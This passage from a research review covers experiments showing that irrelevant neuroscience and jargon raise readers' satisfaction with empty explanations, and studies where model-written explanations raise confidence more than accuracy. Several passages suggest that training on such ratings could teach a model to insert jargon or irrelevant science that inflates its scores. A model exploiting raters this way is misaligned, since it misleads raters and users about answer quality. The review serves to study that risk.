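Only the last two advantages were statistically reliable, and there were too few medical readers to say much about them. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson didn't test anyone's mathematical ability, so something else may explain the difference between fields.

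Ease of reading can't explain this result, because the equation was impossible to understand. But readers could still follow everything before it. One opaque sentence at the end may make the research look more rigorous while barely reducing the text's readability. Oppenheimer's inflated essays, by contrast, were hard to read throughout.

### Who is susceptible

Väth and colleagues used the neuroscience items to test the role of expertise. Their first data came from a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen, where 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated how satisfying one explanation was, from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating considerably, from 0.83 to 0.28, and raised the circular one's only slightly, from −0.04 to 0.07.

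The raters were science students in a class about scientific standards, which may have made them more wary, and they rated only one item. The results also varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings. This variation is a reason to be cautious about the 2008 results from 22 neuroscience students.

For their preregistered second study, Väth and colleagues recruited 430 people online, ranging from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. They put the neuroscience in a separate sentence so that the wording of the explanation itself stayed the same, which removes most of the problem that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had identified. Neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Estimates from their statistical model imply that, for someone whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, adding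 neuroscience raised ratings about as much as replacing a circular explanation with a good one. The benefit disappeared slightly above the level of a natural science degree, and for neuroscience academics, adding neuroscience lowered ratings. These estimates are rough because they rest on the assumption that the effect changes steadily from one level of expertise to the next.

Väth and colleagues' participants rated good explanations 0.69 points higher than circular ones, compared with 1.16 points in the 2008 study, almost entirely because they rated the circular explanations higher. There was also no sign that adding neuroscience raised ratings of circular explanations more than ratings of good ones, which had been the most striking feature of the original result. Ratings varied about as much between phenomena as between good and circular explanations, so an experiment with only a few items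 could easily give a misleading result.

### Which questions and comparisons produce the largest effect

In 2023 Bennett and McLaughlin published a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, which Väth and colleagues cite as confirming the effect. It covered only people without expertise in a relevant field. Irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings of explanations by 0.25 standard deviations on average. Assuming a bell curve again, an explanation with neuroscience would be rated higher than one without it about 57% of the time.

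Results differed so much between experiments that a new one could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. The average may also be somewhat too high. When a study had several versions, Bennett and McLaughlin used the one with the most neuroscience, and three of the four unpublished studies they located found no effect.

Neuroscience in words had a stronger effect than brain images, as the work of Michael and colleagues would suggest. The effect also depended on what participants were asked. In between-subjects experiments, excluding a few extreme results, it was 0.28 when people rated their satisfaction, the quality of the explanation or how well they felt they understood it, and 0.09 when they said whether they agreed with the material or found it convincing. Effects on mock jurors' verdicts were also weaker than those on satisfaction, and several studies found none.

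In one experiment that Bennett and McLaughlin describe, neuroscience greatly increased people's sense of understanding, by 0.94 standard deviations, but did not make the material more convincing or affect their ability to spot a flaw in it. Evidently, people can find an explanation more satisfying without believing it more. Raters who score a model answer's overall quality or pick the better of two answers are reporting something closer to satisfaction than to belief. Training on their ratings could therefore teach a model to include irrelevant science, even if the raters would say, when asked directly, that it did not persuade them.

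The effect was also larger in within-subjects designs (0.28) than in between-subjects designs (0.18). Raters may therefore be more susceptible when they choose between two answers, as they do when developers collect preference data. But the evidence for this is indirect. The within-subjects effect was no larger than the effect on satisfaction in between-subjects experiments, so the question raters were asked may explain some of the gap. Many within-subjects experiments also differ from preference data because raters don't compare two explanations of the same phenomenon. The students in Fernandez-Duque's experiment, for example, saw explanations with and without neuroscience, but each explained a different phenomenon.

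An experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues gives more direct evidence that comparison matters, although it used brain images. People who had already seen a version without a brain image rated the version with an image 0.5 standard deviations higher. When the version with the image came first, the image made no difference. A commentary published by KNKX (2013), a public radio station, suggests that such images have an effect when they stand out and people lack a better basis for judging the research. Both conditions could easily be met when a rater compares two answers on an unfamiliar subject.

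The experiment most like the collection of preference data is also by Weisberg and colleagues. About 260 students and online workers saw a good and a circular explanation of the same phenomenon side by side, and chose the more satisfying one or said they were equal. They chose the good explanation in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, 51.7% when only the circular one did, and 72.0% when both did. The last result fits the Bradley-Terry rule's prediction that a bonus for neuroscience cancels out when both answers have it.

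Of the participants' written justifications that mentioned the brain, 84% cited it as a point in the explanation's favour. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another objected that such an explanation "just states where the processing is occurring".

The students accounted for most of the drop. Among the online workers, who are more like the crowdworkers that developers hire, adding neuroscience to only the circular explanation made no reliable difference compared with adding it to neither. The experiment also can't show how much neuroscience increases an explanation's appeal, because every pair differed in quality and the researchers counted "both are equal" as a failure to pick the good explanation. Measuring that increase would require counterfactual pairs, as in later comparisons of plain and jargon-laden model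 answers.

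## Jargon in empty and complete explanations

In psychology experiments, including Weisberg's and Eriksson's, readers liked explanations more when technical material was added. Researchers in science communication, however, found that technical terms made texts harder to follow. Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo noticed that the two groups had run different experiments. Researchers who found a benefit had mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were, while those who found harm had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine preregistered experiments, with 6,698 participants in all, that separate the effects of these differences.

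### Crushed candy

Some hard candy gives off a spark of light when crushed. Cruz and Lombrozo wrote a circular explanation in plain words: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." In a second version, they added that "charged leptons collide" (leptons are particles such as electrons) and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. In a third, they replaced the plain words with jargon: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released." None of the three versions explains why crushing candy produces light.

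They also wrote three versions of a complete explanation, which said that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the electricity discharges, and the candy absorbs some of that energy and gives it off as visible light. They put a "minimal" explanation, which gave only part of the mechanism, between the circular and complete ones.

Study 1A tested the circular explanations, 1B the minimal ones and 1C the complete ones, each with more than 700 people recruited online. Every participant read one explanation of the candy, one of the crystals known as wine diamonds, and one of a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. One of the three was plain, one had added jargon, and one had jargon in place of plain words. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how satisfying and how comprehensible it was. The table gives the plain version's average rating and the number of points by which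 jargon changed it (the coefficient b in the researchers' statistical models):

| Explanation | Rating | Plain version | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circular | Satisfying | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Circular | Comprehensible | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | Satisfying | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Minimal | Comprehensible | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Satisfying | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
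| Complete | Comprehensible | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The changes of −0.10, −0.02 and −0.08 are too small to distinguish from zero. All the others are statistically reliable.

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Assuming the ratings followed a bell curve with the observed spread, a randomly chosen rating of a circular explanation with added jargon would be higher than one of a plain version about 60% of the time. Adding jargon raised the average to 3.49, a little over 40% of the way from the plain circular explanations to the plain complete ones, so readers did not treat it as a full substitute for an explanation. This comparison is rough because different people rated the circular and complete explanations.

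When jargon replaced the plain words in a circular explanation, satisfaction rose by 0.40 while comprehensibility fell by 0.48, so ease of reading can't have caused the rise. This is the best evidence so far that jargon and fluency affect ratings separately.

The larger rise of 0.68 may be partly due to length. The circular explanations with added jargon had 20–22 words, compared with 10–15 for the plain ones, and readers tend to like longer explanations. The replacement versions matched the plain ones in length, but they make it harder to notice that an explanation only restates the question. The candy one, for example, no longer mentions crushing. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had the same worry about the neuroscience experiments.

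*Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025), a commentary on the study, says that scientists writing for the public must choose between technical language, which conveys precision and authority, and simpler language, which is clearer. The study's results clearly favor simpler language for complete explanations, since jargon helped only explanations with little content. Adding jargon to complete explanations lowered comprehensibility by more than half a point without raising satisfaction, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered both.

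### Do readers think jargon fills a gap?

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers can tell when a plain circular explanation leaves something out, but assume that jargon supplies the missing part. Someone who reads that burning scented candles leads to bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair" may not know what that term means. They assume it refers to whatever connects candles to cancer, so the explanation seems more complete than it would without the term.

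In Study 2A, 1,014 people each read two explanations on different topics, one plain and one with added jargon. Half saw only circular explanations, and the other half saw only complete ones. The researchers added two topics, food waste in landfills and the relationship between urban areas and climate change. They also asked participants to what extent each explanation had gaps, meaning it lacked information needed for a complete explanation.

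Adding jargon again raised satisfaction with circular explanations, by 0.80 points, and made no difference to satisfaction with complete ones (−0.04). It also made both kinds of explanation seem to have fewer gaps, though the effect was weaker for complete ones. In a mediation analysis, 0.48 points of the effect on satisfaction with circular explanations were associated with the change in perceived gaps, and 0.37 points were not. There was no reliable mediation for complete explanations.

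The gap-filling account predicts this result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because participants rated gaps and satisfaction one after the other on the same page, and "has no gaps" is close in meaning to "is satisfying". A reader with a good general impression of an explanation would probably rate it higher on both. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that raters marked down off-topic answers for factual accuracy. The mediation analysis can't separate the effect of a general impression from that of a specific belief about gaps.

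Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that perceived expertise can't fully account for jargon's effect on satisfaction. Participants in Study 2A thought that both circular and complete explanations came from a more expert source when they contained jargon. If people were simply more satisfied with what experts tell them, jargon should have raised satisfaction with both, but it didn't make the complete ones more satisfying.

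Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations but not complete ones, although it may cancel a reward for apparent expertise when the explanation is complete. Adding jargon reduced the comprehensibility of complete explanations by 0.55 points in Study 1C and that of circular ones by only 0.10 in Study 1A, but replacing the words of a circular explanation with jargon reduced it by 0.48. That replacement still raised satisfaction by 0.40, while adding jargon to complete explanations didn't raise it at all. Perceived expertise could still explain some of the 0.37 points that perceived gaps don't account for, and jargon raised it somewhat more for circular explanations than for complete ones.

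### Words that mean nothing

Real jargon can be informative. Cells use base excision repair to fix damaged DNA, and a reader who notices the word "repair" might work out that the candles interfere with DNA repair. In that case the explanation with jargon would be slightly better than the plain one and would deserve some of its higher rating.

Study 2B removed this possibility by scrambling the letters of the technical terms. For example, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The researchers searched online to make sure that the new words meant nothing. The 509 participants still rated circular explanations containing these words as more satisfying, and as having fewer gaps, than plain ones. This time, perceived gaps statistically accounted for 0.32 points, or about three-quarters of the effect, and the remaining 0.10 points were not reliable.

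Those two figures add up to 0.42, about half the corresponding total of 0.85 for real jargon in Study 2A. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but invented words apparently raised satisfaction less than real ones did. Readers may have learned something from the real terms, or they may find a word more convincing if they half remember it from school, as many will with "hydrolysis".

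Study 2C put the explanations into mock social media posts and used even less jargon. According to Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities*, the only jargon in the candy post was the invented word "plotens", in the claim that light appears when "candy plotens are crushed". The posts with and without jargon were almost exactly the same length. In the earlier experiments, participants had first rated how "jargony" each text was. The researchers dropped that question because it may have drawn attention to the vocabulary. Each of the 1,012 participants rated one post, and those who saw the invented term were about 0.29 points more satisfied. Perceived gaps accounted for all of this difference.

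The effect is small, but it is hard to attribute to anything except a meaningless word. The test wasn't purely between-subjects, however, because everyone had already seen two posts on other topics, one with jargon and one without. The researchers did this partly to make people more sensitive to jargon.

The minimal explanations from Study 1B fit the gap-filling account less well. In the plain one about candles, burning them causes "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" that end in uncontrolled cell replication, but the changes aren't specified. The version with added jargon fills this obvious gap by describing damage to DNA and its repair, in terms that few readers would know. Yet adding jargon didn't change readers' satisfaction. Readers may not have noticed the gap, since they rated plain minimal explanations much closer to complete ones than to circular ones. The jargon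 also made the explanations harder to understand, which may have cancelled out a benefit. The researchers didn't ask about gaps in that experiment, so the data can't show whether either reason is right.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Researchers can test the account more directly by making readers notice the gaps and seeing whether jargon loses its appeal. Cruz and Lombrozo took their methods from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. For example, most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it.

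Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* outlines their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

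Participants rated their understanding higher before writing the explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of movie plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the same overestimation among experts and children.

The usual interpretation is that people mistake general familiarity for knowledge of the steps, and discover which steps they don't know when they have to write them all down. People might be satisfied with "charged leptons collide" because of a similar mistake. If so, having to explain what happens when the leptons collide should make them less satisfied.

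### A follow-up question and an explanation of one's own

In Study 3A, 1,026 participants each read and rated two explanations, one plain and one with added jargon. About half the participants saw circular explanations and the rest saw complete ones. After rating each explanation, they spent at least 30 seconds answering a follow-up question about it, then rated the original explanation again. For the candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate, and only the complete explanation contained the answer.

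In Study 3B, 512 people read and rated four circular explanations, two plain and two with jargon. They then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon, at their own pace, and rated the originals again.

The researchers report jargon's average effect over the two sets of ratings and how much that effect changed between them. In Study 3A the average was 0.75 points and the change was −0.41. The effect before the task must have been half the change above the average, and the effect afterwards half the change below it:

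before: 0.75 + 0.41/2 ≈ 0.96

after: 0.75 − 0.41/2 ≈ 0.55

In Study 3B the average was 0.81 and the change −0.55, so the effect fell from about 1.09 to 0.54. The same arithmetic gives the change in ratings for explanations with and without jargon:

| Task | Jargon's effect before | Jargon's effect after | Change in ratings with jargon | Change in plain ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answering a question (3A) | 0.96 | 0.55 | −0.22 | +0.19 |
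| Writing an explanation (3B) | 1.09 | 0.54 | −0.42 | +0.13 |

Both tasks cut the effect of jargon roughly in half. Even after trying and mostly failing to explain why candy sparks, people rated the empty explanation about half a point higher with jargon than without it.

In Study 3A, nearly half of the reduction came from people becoming more satisfied with the plain circular explanations, which were as empty as before (see the last column of the table). Answering a question brought the ratings of the two kinds of explanation closer together without making readers much stricter. Writing an explanation worked better, since most of the change came from lower ratings for jargon.

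No group in these experiments rated the explanations twice without a task in between, so some of the reduction might have happened anyway. In Study 3B, participants rated the explanations from memory, and their ratings of the jargon and plain versions might have converged as they forgot the exact wording. The ratings of gaps make this less likely to be the main cause. After participants wrote their own explanations, their ratings of gaps in the jargon versions rose by 0.54 points, while their ratings for the plain versions hardly changed (0.06). Forgetting alone should have moved both towards the middle.

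In Study 3A, people who had read an explanation with jargon also got a follow-up question with jargon, such as how chemicals change cell replication "specifically, in base excision repair". The researchers added the jargon so that participants couldn't answer just by repeating the term. But it may also have made the question harder, and people who struggled with it might have rated the explanation lower for that reason.

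Even so, the two experiments support the gap-filling account better than the mediation analysis in Study 2A could, because the researchers tried to change how large the gaps seemed instead of only measuring it. In Study 3A, jargon raised satisfaction with the complete explanations slightly, by an average of 0.13 points, and answering the question didn't reliably change that effect. Anyone using these tasks with paid raters would also have to justify the extra time.

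### Can readers tell how well they could explain it?

Jargon also affected people's confidence in their own ability to explain. In Study 3B, participants predicted how highly another person would rate their explanation, before and after writing it. Before writing, they predicted ratings about 0.83 points higher for topics they had read about in jargon. After writing, the difference shrank to 0.23 points.

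Most participants couldn't reproduce the jargon. The researchers excluded people who copied from the web, used a language model, looked back at the original explanation, or refused to answer. Among the remaining 374 participants, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any technical terms.

In Study 4, 421 new participants rated the explanations that earlier participants had written. Those that kept some jargon scored 0.92 points higher for quality than those written after reading a plain text. Those that had lost the jargon scored only 0.14 higher, which isn't a reliable difference. The writers chose which terms to use, so the 0.92-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of jargon. Someone who remembered "acidogenesis" may also have read more carefully or written a better explanation overall. But the result does show the preference for jargon in texts that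 the researchers hadn't written.

Participants underestimated how well others would rate their explanations, whether or not they had read jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that those who read jargon would overestimate their ratings. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers then tested calibration in a different sense, by checking whether the people who expected higher ratings tended to get them.

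| Explanation written | Correlation before writing | Correlation after writing |
|---|---:|---:|
| After reading a plain text | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| After reading jargon, with none kept | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| After reading jargon, with some kept | 0.16 | 0.21 |

People who read jargon but failed to use it in their own explanations had almost no idea beforehand how well they would do. Trying to write the explanation improved their predictions, as it did for people who had read plain texts. Predictions did not change reliably for people who kept the jargon, and far fewer explanations kept it.

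The paper's abstract describes this as people becoming "better calibrated", which is accurate but generous. A correlation of 0.16 means the predictions account for less than 3% of the variation in the ratings. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct the correlations for the number of tests they ran. There is much stronger evidence that writing an explanation reduces jargon's effect on satisfaction.

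### Why it can be reasonable to trust jargon

Cruz and Lombrozo call higher ratings for jargon such as "charged leptons collide" inflated because they don't reliably follow the quality of the explanation, but they add that such ratings needn't be irrational. Lombrozo told Horizons that "in many cases, jargon can be a good cue to expertise". Experts use specialist words constantly, and a reader who can't check the chemistry can still notice whether the writer uses the vocabulary of a chemist.

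Jargon's value as a cue depends on how much more often it appears in sound explanations than in bad ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose experts on landfills use the word "acidogenesis" in 60% of their explanations and people who know little about the subject use it in 10%. Seeing the word then multiplies the odds that the writer is an expert by six. If a language model uses the word in 60% of its correct explanations and 50% of its incorrect ones, seeing it multiplies the odds that the explanation is correct by only 1.2. The habit of trusting jargon could therefore serve people well with human writers but mislead them with a model that can easily produce technical vocabulary whether or not its facts are right.

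People may also treat jargon as a placeholder. They don't know what base excision repair is, but they expect that somebody does, and it is somewhat useful to know that an explanation exists and roughly who has it. Most people's knowledge of how vaccines work is like this.

Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, go further and argue that some circular explanations are useful in themselves. In one of their examples, vocal cords change pitch by "modulating the frequency of vibrations" in the air. This explanation only restates in physics terms what changing pitch is, but it points the reader towards the right sort of mechanism, one that can speed up or slow down a vibration.

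In the first experiment, 260 people rated single-sentence explanations for insight on a 100-point scale. Circular explanations in lower-level scientific terms scored about 12 points higher than circular ones in everyday terms, and explanations with a real mechanism scored about 20 points higher. In the second experiment, 89 people rated the scientific-sounding circular explanations. The more insight they reported, the more they thought the explanation would help them search for further information (a correlation of 0.42) and narrow down possible mechanisms (0.50).

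Meyer and Keil also asked participants what they had known beforehand. Those who already knew that pitch is a matter of vibration found the explanation about as insightful as everyone else did, though they should have found it empty if jargon merely impresses people. But only 32 of the 178 ratings came from people who said they had already made that connection, and the statistics were too weak to show that prior knowledge made no difference. The participants also didn't search for anything, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have helped.

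The invented words in Studies 2B and 2C are a problem for this defence. "Plotens" raised satisfaction even though it doesn't direct a reader to any level of science or any useful search term. But real jargon seems to have raised satisfaction more, perhaps partly because it is useful in the way Meyer and Keil describe.

The other main argument is that jargon reminds people of what they don't know. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which lay readers were given arguments about medical questions, either full of technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. Readers of the translated versions agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their verdict and were less interested in consulting an expert, even though the underlying science was just as complicated.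 *A new dimension of simplified science communication* lists several later studies with similar results.

In several studies, Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made people more inclined to seek an expert's advice, which they regard as arguably a benefit. Lay readers usually aren't equipped to judge scientific claims alone. Fick and colleagues set out to test the worry that plain wording makes them forget this.

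It might do little harm if people reading about their own illness become both more satisfied and more inclined to ask a doctor. But someone rating model answers usually has no expert to ask, and a form that collects only an overall score records their satisfaction but not their wish to check.

### Short texts on a few topics

The researchers used three topics in the first three experiments and five in the rest, chosen to be unfamiliar. Their statistical models allow average ratings to differ between topics, but assume jargon has the same effect on every topic. The confidence intervals therefore understate how much the results might change with new topics. Väth and colleagues found large differences between phenomena in the neuroscience experiments. Some of the circular explanations were also emptier than others. The plain one about candles mentions changes in how bladder cells replicate,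 whereas the plain one about candy adds nothing to the question.

The explanations were also short. Even the complete ones with added jargon had at most 71 words, while a chatbot's answer to the same question might have several hundred. Participants rated one explanation at a time rather than choosing between two on the same topic, as raters do for preference data. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that better-informed or more sceptical readers, who might question whether the jargon is relevant, would respond differently.

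None of the explanations came from a language model. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that models might learn people's preference for jargon and use it by default, but they didn't test this. The effect may be smaller for typical model answers, because a capable model asked why candy sparks will usually give at least part of the mechanism, and in Study 1B even a vague partial mechanism was enough to remove jargon's advantage. On this evidence, jargon would be most likely to inflate the ratings of answers that use a technical term in place of the crucial step.

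## Model explanations that feel clear but do not improve performance

Cruz and Lombrozo wrote their explanations themselves and mainly measured how satisfying people found them. Other researchers have given people explanations written by language models and measured both what readers thought of the explanations and how well they then did at a task.

Felt understanding is a reader's own report that they understood something. Tested understanding is what the reader can do afterwards, such as answer questions about a text, solve a similar problem or spot a wrong answer. According to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a paper on explainer videos, people have an illusion of understanding only when how well they think they understand something differs from how well they actually do, and detecting this requires an objective test. The illusion of explanatory depth is a well-known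 example.

### Longer explanations and more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be right. The 301 participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, some to multiple-choice exam questions and others to trivia. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

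In the first experiments, people read the models' usual explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often they were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants scored 59–60%, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure applied to the models' internal probabilities gave 75–78%.

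Another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The barest responses, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident, but not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the barest responses, and a Bayesian test favoured no difference by about four to one.

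These percentages probably understate how useful ordinary explanations are, because the researchers told the models how certain to sound regardless of whether the answer was right. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. Told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Still, in the first experiments, people did only slightly better with the usual explanations.

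After judging each multiple-choice answer, participants answered the question themselves. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5's help and 45% with PaLM 2's, about as often as the models (52% and 47%). They agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Steyvers and colleagues also looked at only the cases where an explanation sounded about as certain as the model was. In these cases, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate because they didn't know what to put in place of the answers they doubted. A rater mostly needs to know which answers to doubt, so a study that measures only how well people solve problems could miss a benefit that matters for ratings.

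*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with clickable sources. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Explanations and sources both made people more confident and raised their ratings of how well the response justified its answer. But explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Higher ratings therefore didn't show whether a feature made people easier to mislead or protected them.

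People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, which makes this result less certain.

### Persuasive explanations

A more persuasive explanation doesn't necessarily have more influence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people short descriptions of students or workers. The participants predicted whether the student had passed a course, or whether the worker earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter got no explanation, and the rest read one that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading difficulty.

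None of the explanations measurably changed how accurate people were. Compared with the prediction alone, the neutral explanations made people follow GPT-4o more often. The mildly persuasive ones seemed to do the same, but that result was not statistically significant, and the effect weakened with the extremely persuasive ones. The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. They suggest that people may not have found the extreme explanations convincing. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have made them warier. Raters of model answers seldom get this feedback.

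In an exploratory analysis, the explanations increased reliance on GPT-4o's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones. Because GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, following it more could still have improved accuracy slightly. If both kinds of reliance rose by 5 percentage points, for example, accuracy would rise by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from the explanations but not a small one.

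### Explanations that machine judges preferred

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test rules out about half the possible faults, whatever its result. The researchers had language models turn a program for this strategy into written explanations, then had three language models, in some cases the same ones that wrote the explanations, score them. In two other subjects, the scoring models rated explanations produced this way above hand-written ones that had taught people successfully in earlier studies.

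The researchers then analysed results from 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The researchers tested everyone on circuits and on two similar problems: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups didn't differ reliably on any of these tests.

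The expert explanations did seem to help the 56 people who had done best on their first trial. On circuits, these people scored about one standard deviation higher with the expert explanations than with either the models' explanations or no explanation. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and also divided the participants in several other ways, so the difference may be due to chance.

The learners never rated the explanations, so the trial can't show whether they felt they understood more than they did. It is better evidence about the automated judges that developers increasingly use in place of human raters. These judges gave higher scores for depth and detail, which may have made the explanations too complicated for the task. They also gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit. The researchers found this critical error in their own check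 of the explanations.

### Better ratings and better answers

In an experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the explanations that people rated highest also helped them most. The researchers gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and paid them for each right answer. Everyone saw an answer predicted by ChatGPT-5. Three of the four groups of 20 also saw something else, which they rated from 1 to 5:

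| Shown with the prediction | Felt understanding | Clarity | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanations | 4.40 | 4.40 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Experts' explanations | 3.85 | 3.70 | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's stated probabilities | 3.26 | 3.74 | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

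The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on six out of ten. Anyone who always copied it would have scored 60%, so the people who averaged 72.5% can't just have been deferring to it more. Their average was 24 points higher than with the prediction alone. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right predictions and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. They still corrected fewer than half of the wrong predictions.

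With only 20 people per group, the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong predictions, so one of them is probably wrong. Separate comparisons between the groups do support the difference in accuracy.

The model's 60% accuracy came from the choice of questions and doesn't reflect what AI can do on the LSAT. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a model answered every question correctly. With a model that good, most people would score higher by copying every answer than by using their own judgement, and they would get little practice at spotting its rare mistakes.

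Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations made people more confident but not more accurate on visual puzzles, in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In the study, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing a model's prediction, and after also seeing an explanation in words or as a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction, then stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Confidence barely changed with the prediction (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale), but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

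### Can the reader check the explanation?

The LSAT explanations may have worked because readers could check them. An LSAT reasoning question contains the argument to be analysed, so readers can compare each claim in the explanation with the text. Many of the exam questions used by Steyvers and colleagues require outside knowledge. The student records used by Marusich and colleagues don't settle whether a student passed, so even careful reading can't establish that a prediction is wrong. The results of Kim and colleagues also fit this idea, since readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject and can check claims against sources.

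But the visual puzzles also contained everything needed to solve them, so this can't be the full answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to apply a verbal explanation to a visual pattern. The written explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes had trouble counting the shapes.

The researchers also gave the models different instructions for the two tasks, asking for the reasoning behind the best choice on the visual puzzles and for a sentence or two on each of the four choices on the LSAT. When the model picked the wrong LSAT answer, readers therefore still had a description of the right one, which may have helped them notice the mistake. However, the experts' explanations helped much less, even though they also came from a set that covered wrong choices.

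The experiments can't separate these possibilities because the tasks, models and explanations all differed. A better test would give all readers the same LSAT questions and predictions, but show half of them an argument for the predicted answer only and the other half comments on every choice.

### Average ratings and individual ratings

Readers can also rate a text highly because it really is easier to understand. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google had a model simplify 31 texts on subjects including medicine, law and finance. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either the original or the simplified versions. Those who read the simplified texts rated them 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale and scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions, so the higher ratings for ease were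 at least partly deserved.

Even when average ratings and average comprehension both rise, an individual's rating may be a poor guide to what that person understood. *ReLay* (2026) compared fixed summaries written by experts with personalised ones that a model wrote in response to readers' questions. The personalised summaries scored higher on average for both ratings and comprehension. Yet people who gave higher ratings didn't understand more, with correlations no larger than 0.08. The reported p-values suggest a sample of only about 50 people, so a modest correlation could have gone undetected. Some people also rate everything generously, which would hide a connection between ratings and understanding.

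People can feel that they understand an AI system even when much of what they are told about it is wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict an AI system's decisions after seeing explanations of them. The researchers made the explanations less correct for some groups. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct. Participants' ability to predict the decisions fell faster than their reported understanding. Reported understanding correlated with prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct and participants were already predicting accurately, and even then the correlations were just 0.21 to 0.33.

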